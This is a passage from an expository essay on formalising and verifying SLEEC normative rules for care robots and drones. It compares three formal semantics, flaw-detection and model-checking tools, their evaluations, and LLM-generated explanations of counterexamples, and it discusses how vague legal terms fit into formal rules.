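| 0 | A dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened | The same |
| 5 | The user undresses to wash | The same |
| 20 | The robot opens the curtains | The robot waits |
| 35 | | The user is dressed again, and the robot opens the curtains |
| Verdict | Complies | Violates the rule |

Whoever wrote the exception to protect the user's privacy would surely want the opposite verdicts.

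The rule also lets the robot open the curtains immediately for a user who is undressed when making the request, because the exception removes the duty to open them but doesn't forbid opening them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, defend this reading of "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will miss it if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add without contradiction that she may still attend remotely, so the suggestion isn't part of the sentence's meaning. This reading is probably right for English, but a resident who agreed to the curtain rule may well have relied on the suggestion that the robot would keep the curtains closed while they were undressed.

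The author can add the ban by writing "unless *underDressed* then not *OpenCurtain* within 30 minutes". Run A would still comply, because the user was dressed at minute 0. To exclude Run A, the author needs a second rule with a different trigger, such as the user starting to undress.

### Three semantics

Researchers have given SLEEC rules at least three formal semantics.

Getir Yaman and colleagues use tock-CSP, a process algebra with discrete time, which describes a system by the orders in which events can happen. An event named *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule becomes a process, and a robot's design can too, so the model checker FDR can compare the two. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it supports checking both whether the rules are consistent and whether the agent complies with them. They say that temporal logic could support only the compliance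 check. That seems too strong, because van Riemsdijk and colleagues use a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) to test whether a set of norms is satisfiable.

The satisfiability-based work uses first-order logic over relational objects (FOL*). Every occurrence of an event and every reading of the measures is an object with a time attached. The curtain rule requires that each request made while the user is not undressed has a curtain-opening event within 30 minutes. A solver called LEGOS searches for a collection of objects that makes all the formulas true and so describes a run.

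Troquard and colleagues translate the rules into classical propositional logic. Their curtain rule has no time limit but has more exceptions. If the user is undressed, the robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. With *a* for "the user asks", *d* for "dressed", *h* for "highly distressed", and *o*, *n* and *s* for the duties to open, not to open and to explain, the rule becomes

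(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*).

The robot sets *a*, *d* and *h* from its sensors and derives its duties. The formula is at most quadratically longer than the original rule.

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules entails an obligation is coNP-complete, even when every condition and obligation is a single variable or its negation. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if all the conditions are negated variables and all the obligations are unnegated ones. In the hardness proof, the same variable can be an obligation in one rule and a condition in another. A robot that has sensed the value of every condition, and whose duties are simple lists of actions, avoids this difficulty because it only has to look up which parts of each rule apply.

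### Different verdicts on the same rule

The semantics can differ on what a rule requires when it sets no time limit for a response. One of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules requires the drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts near a person. They then add a limit of 2 seconds, because a later alarm might come after the recording has violated the person's privacy. The original rule therefore seems to set no limit. In the FOL* semantics, an omitted limit means zero, so the alarm must sound at the instant the camera starts. A drone that sounds the alarm one second later obeys the rule on the first reading but breaks it on the second.

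This also affects which rules a tool classifies as redundant. Suppose one rule requires a robot to signal when a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The FOL* analysis classifies the 30-minute curtain rule as redundant, which is correct only if the signal is immediate. If the signal could come an hour after the request, the curtain rule would still be needed.

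Another disagreement is about how to read chains of "unless". For instance, the drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. The last exception cancels everything before it in the SLEEC language, but only the exception just before it in Troquard and colleagues' translation.

| Person nearby | Above 35°C | SLEEC language | Classical translation |
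|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that such heat indicates a fire, so the drone should be free to film. This fits the SLEEC reading. Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing in a footnote. Their curtain example doesn't distinguish the two readings, because the curtains are opened for a distressed user under both.

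The classical translation also treats the duties to open and not to open the curtain as unrelated variables. A set of rules can therefore entail both and still be consistent, unless someone adds a formula that makes them mutually exclusive. The other two semantics treat "not *OpenCurtain*" as a ban on the event itself, so the conflict arises without an extra formula.

### Five kinds of flaw

LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool built on the FOL* semantics, checks a set of rules for five kinds of flaw. The last column of the table shows how many genuine cases it found in nine case studies.

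| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| *Vacuous conflict*: a rule can never apply without a violation | "Open within 30 minutes of a request" and "don't open within 40 minutes of a request" | 0 |
| *Situational conflict*: rules clash in some circumstances | The curtain rule and a ban on opening for 30 minutes after the user starts to undress | 20 |
| *Redundancy*: the other rules already imply this one | The 30-minute curtain rule, given an immediate signal and a 20-minute limit after it | 8 |
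| *Over-restriction*: the rules exclude something the system should do | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but should stay with the user for 30 | 2 |
| *Insufficiency*: the rules allow something they should prevent | The curtain rule allows the robot to open the curtains on an undressed user | 38 |

The tool turns most of these checks into a search for a run. To test a rule for redundancy, the solver looks for a run that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. To test for insufficiency, it looks for a run that obeys every rule but still contains the unwanted behaviour. Any run it finds serves as a counterexample. If no such run exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible for a conflict, redundancy or over-restriction.

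Situational conflicts are harder to find, because the tool must find a situation in which *every* continuation breaks a rule. It checks only for situations where a rule applies but its response is already blocked. It misses conflicts that arise only from something the rules force the agent to do later, so an empty list doesn't prove there are no situational conflicts.

The checks for insufficiency and over-restriction depend most directly on the authors' intentions, since somebody has to write down what the rules should prevent or allow. These statements can be wrong too. The paper's formula for a privacy concern about the curtains describes a request from a user who is *not* undressed, and a later example uses the same formula for a desirable behaviour. A solver can process the formula whether or not it is right, so only a reader would notice the mistake.

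### What the evaluations measured

The nine case studies included robots for care and manufacturing, a forest-protection drone and a system for checking data-processing agreements. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 per system. They reviewed the rules by hand, and the tool then checked each system's rules in under a minute. The group dismissed six further reports as spurious, all about insufficiency. To fix the genuine flaws, they usually added a rule (60% of changes) or refined one (23%).

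The figures in the table add up to 68 genuine flaws, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and its table of repairs covers 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for what appears to be the same 233 rules. On any of these counts, the tool found many flaws that a manual review had missed. The eight experts were co-authors of the paper, though a separate group of authors developed the method. Nobody counted the flaws that both the review and the tool missed.

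Kolyakov and colleagues later improved the tool's explanations and tested them with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each participant used the old version on two systems and the new version on two others. The new version shows only the measures relevant to a conflict, for example 3 instead of 21. All four participants were faster with it, taking about 43% less time in total on conflicts and 52% less on insufficiency. Part of the gain came from automatic code completion, which the old version lacked. The experiment did not test whether the repaired rules were what the participants wanted.

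### From a principle to a working robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, fit these tools into a process with five stages:

1. List the agent's capabilities.
2. Derive rules from principles, with the help of the people affected.
3. Check the rules for flaws.
4. Build the agent.
5. Verify that it complies.

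If a stage fails and revising earlier ones doesn't help, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues consider that a good outcome, because it keeps an agent that could violate norms out of use.

Their example is ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. In the second stage, the team chooses a *proxy* for each principle, meaning something the robot can detect or do that stands in for it. For example, the user's assent to an emergency call is a proxy for autonomy. Two of the resulting rules are:

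- *Smoke rule*: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- *Fall rule*: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

These rules conflict if the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds within the next two minutes, because the ban then covers the whole time allowed for reporting the fire. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. But then, even when there is no fire, the robot may call against the user's wishes after one minute instead of four, which an exception for fires would have avoided.

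The shorter ban doesn't remove every conflict either. Suppose the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds, and the robot still hasn't called. The robot must now call within 30 seconds, but it must not call for the next minute. This is a situational conflict as the satisfiability-based work defines it, although a robot that reported the fire immediately would avoid it.

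The check for over-restriction reveals a more serious problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so the fall rule forbids the robot to call for the first four minutes and never requires it to call. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new capability to detect whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

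In the fourth stage, the team uses the rules to label training data and turns them into guardrails that block actions while the robot runs. (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also applies SLEEC rules at run time, with a model in ASMETA, a toolset for abstract state machines.) Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for the revised fall rule as preventing a call unless the user assents or a more urgent trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. The description omits the condition about responsiveness, so a robot built to match it would again leave an unconscious person without help. It also gives fires a priority that the checked rules don't contain. This may be a loose summary, but it shows that a norm's meaning can change after the norm has passed every check.

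### Checking a RoboChart model

In the last stage, engineers model the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language based on state machines with time limits. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, and the model checker compares the translation with the rules. SLEEC-TK, the toolkit that Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt (2024) present in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification*, automates the comparison.

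Standard notions of conformance can't separate what a robot does for its mission from how it perceives its surroundings. The toolkit's notion of conformance treats measures as a special case. For example, if a rule mentions the temperature, the robot doesn't need its own thermometer as long as it can get the temperature another way.

One candidate design for ALMI mistakenly gives the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The checker returns a run in which the robot tells the user that it is time to eat and starts fetching ingredients. The user then falls. The robot keeps fetching for three minutes before it abandons the task. Two minutes later it establishes that the user assents and calls for help, one minute past the limit in the fall rule. The engineers have to change the design so that a fall interrupts the task. Once a model passes the check, existing tools can generate code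 from it, which avoids errors in translating the design by hand.

### What language models add

Formal tools treat event names as arbitrary labels. One example in the satisfiability-based work calls an event *UserFallen* and another calls it *PatientFallen*. If both names appeared in one set of rules, a solver would treat them as unrelated and could miss a conflict between rules that use them. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) mentions earlier work that uses language models to find such relations between an agent's capabilities, which then serve as additional premises for the formal analysis. A wrong relation could make the solver report a false conflict or hide a real flaw, so someone should review the relations first.

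Kleijwegt and colleagues instead use a language model to explain the model checker's counterexamples, which are lists of events and clock ticks that most lawyers would find hard to interpret. Their tool, SLEEC-LLM, gives a language model the rules, their formal semantics, the counterexample and a description of the system. The language model then describes the scenario in plain language and suggests two repairs.

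Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with planted conflicts, first with the language model and then, for a different system, without it.

| System | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 4 of 4 conflicts resolved in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 resolved in 25 minutes |
| Forest drone | 4 of 4 resolved in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 resolved in 25 minutes |

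Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax. With only two groups, differences between the participants could explain part of the result. The study also didn't measure how accurate the explanations were. To repair a conflict, the tool can suggest deleting a rule, which resolves the conflict just as well as a careful exception does. If the deleted rule protected the user's privacy, the experts would have a consistent set of rules that no longer did what they wanted.

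### Keeping the interpretation visible

A SLEEC measure can hide a legal or ethical judgement inside the robot's software. The rule mentions only *underDressed*, and the code that computes its value determines whether a person in a bathrobe counts as underdressed. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* discusses eFLINT, a language that makes it easier to state such judgements separately. An eFLINT specification declares facts, acts and duties, and can define one fact in terms of others.

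For example, a specification of a privacy law could say that a company may process data only with valid consent, and define "valid consent" in a separate rule. If two lawyers disagree about whether a ticked box is enough, they can each write a version of that rule and run the same cases under both. They will then know which cases depend on the answer, though they may still disagree about it. A SLEEC author could get some of this benefit by documenting how the robot computes each measure, but the consistency checks would not cover that documentation.

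### Terms such as "reasonable"

Some lawyers would object that no definition can do this for terms such as "reasonable" or "fair". People apply these terms case by case, and legislators often choose them because they can't foresee every case. A formal definition fixes the boundary in advance, so it replaces the legal standard with a different one. This problem arises in the Australian telecommunications code, which requires companies to resolve complaints fairly, and in the curtain rule, which mentions a "highly distressed" user.

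One reply is to use a proxy. The robot doesn't need a complete theory of autonomy, only something it can detect that tracks autonomy well enough for its particular job. The fall rule shows how a proxy can fail, since a user who doesn't assent may have refused or may be unconscious. It also shows that a formal check can expose a bad proxy, provided somebody has written down what the robot must still be able to do.

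A rule can also leave the term undefined and treat it as a measure whose value a person supplies. A company's software could ask a member of staff whether a complaint was resolved fairly, then check what follows from the answer. This respects the legal standard, but a robot that must decide within seconds whether its user is highly distressed can't use this approach. It has to rely on a threshold or a trained classifier, and the verdict on its compliance will be only as reliable as that component.

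Authors can also add exceptions as new cases come up. Calinescu and colleagues concede that this process has no natural end, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They call for methods that help stakeholders agree on how to rank values, and for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a formal rule captures the whole meaning of "reasonable", and much weaker against the checks themselves. The smoke rule and the fall rule conflict no matter how the robot detects assent, and an emergency call five minutes after a fall is late no matter how the robot detects the fall. But a finding that the robot respected its user's autonomy depends on whether assent was a good proxy in that case, and a person who knows the user is better placed to judge that than a model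 checker.
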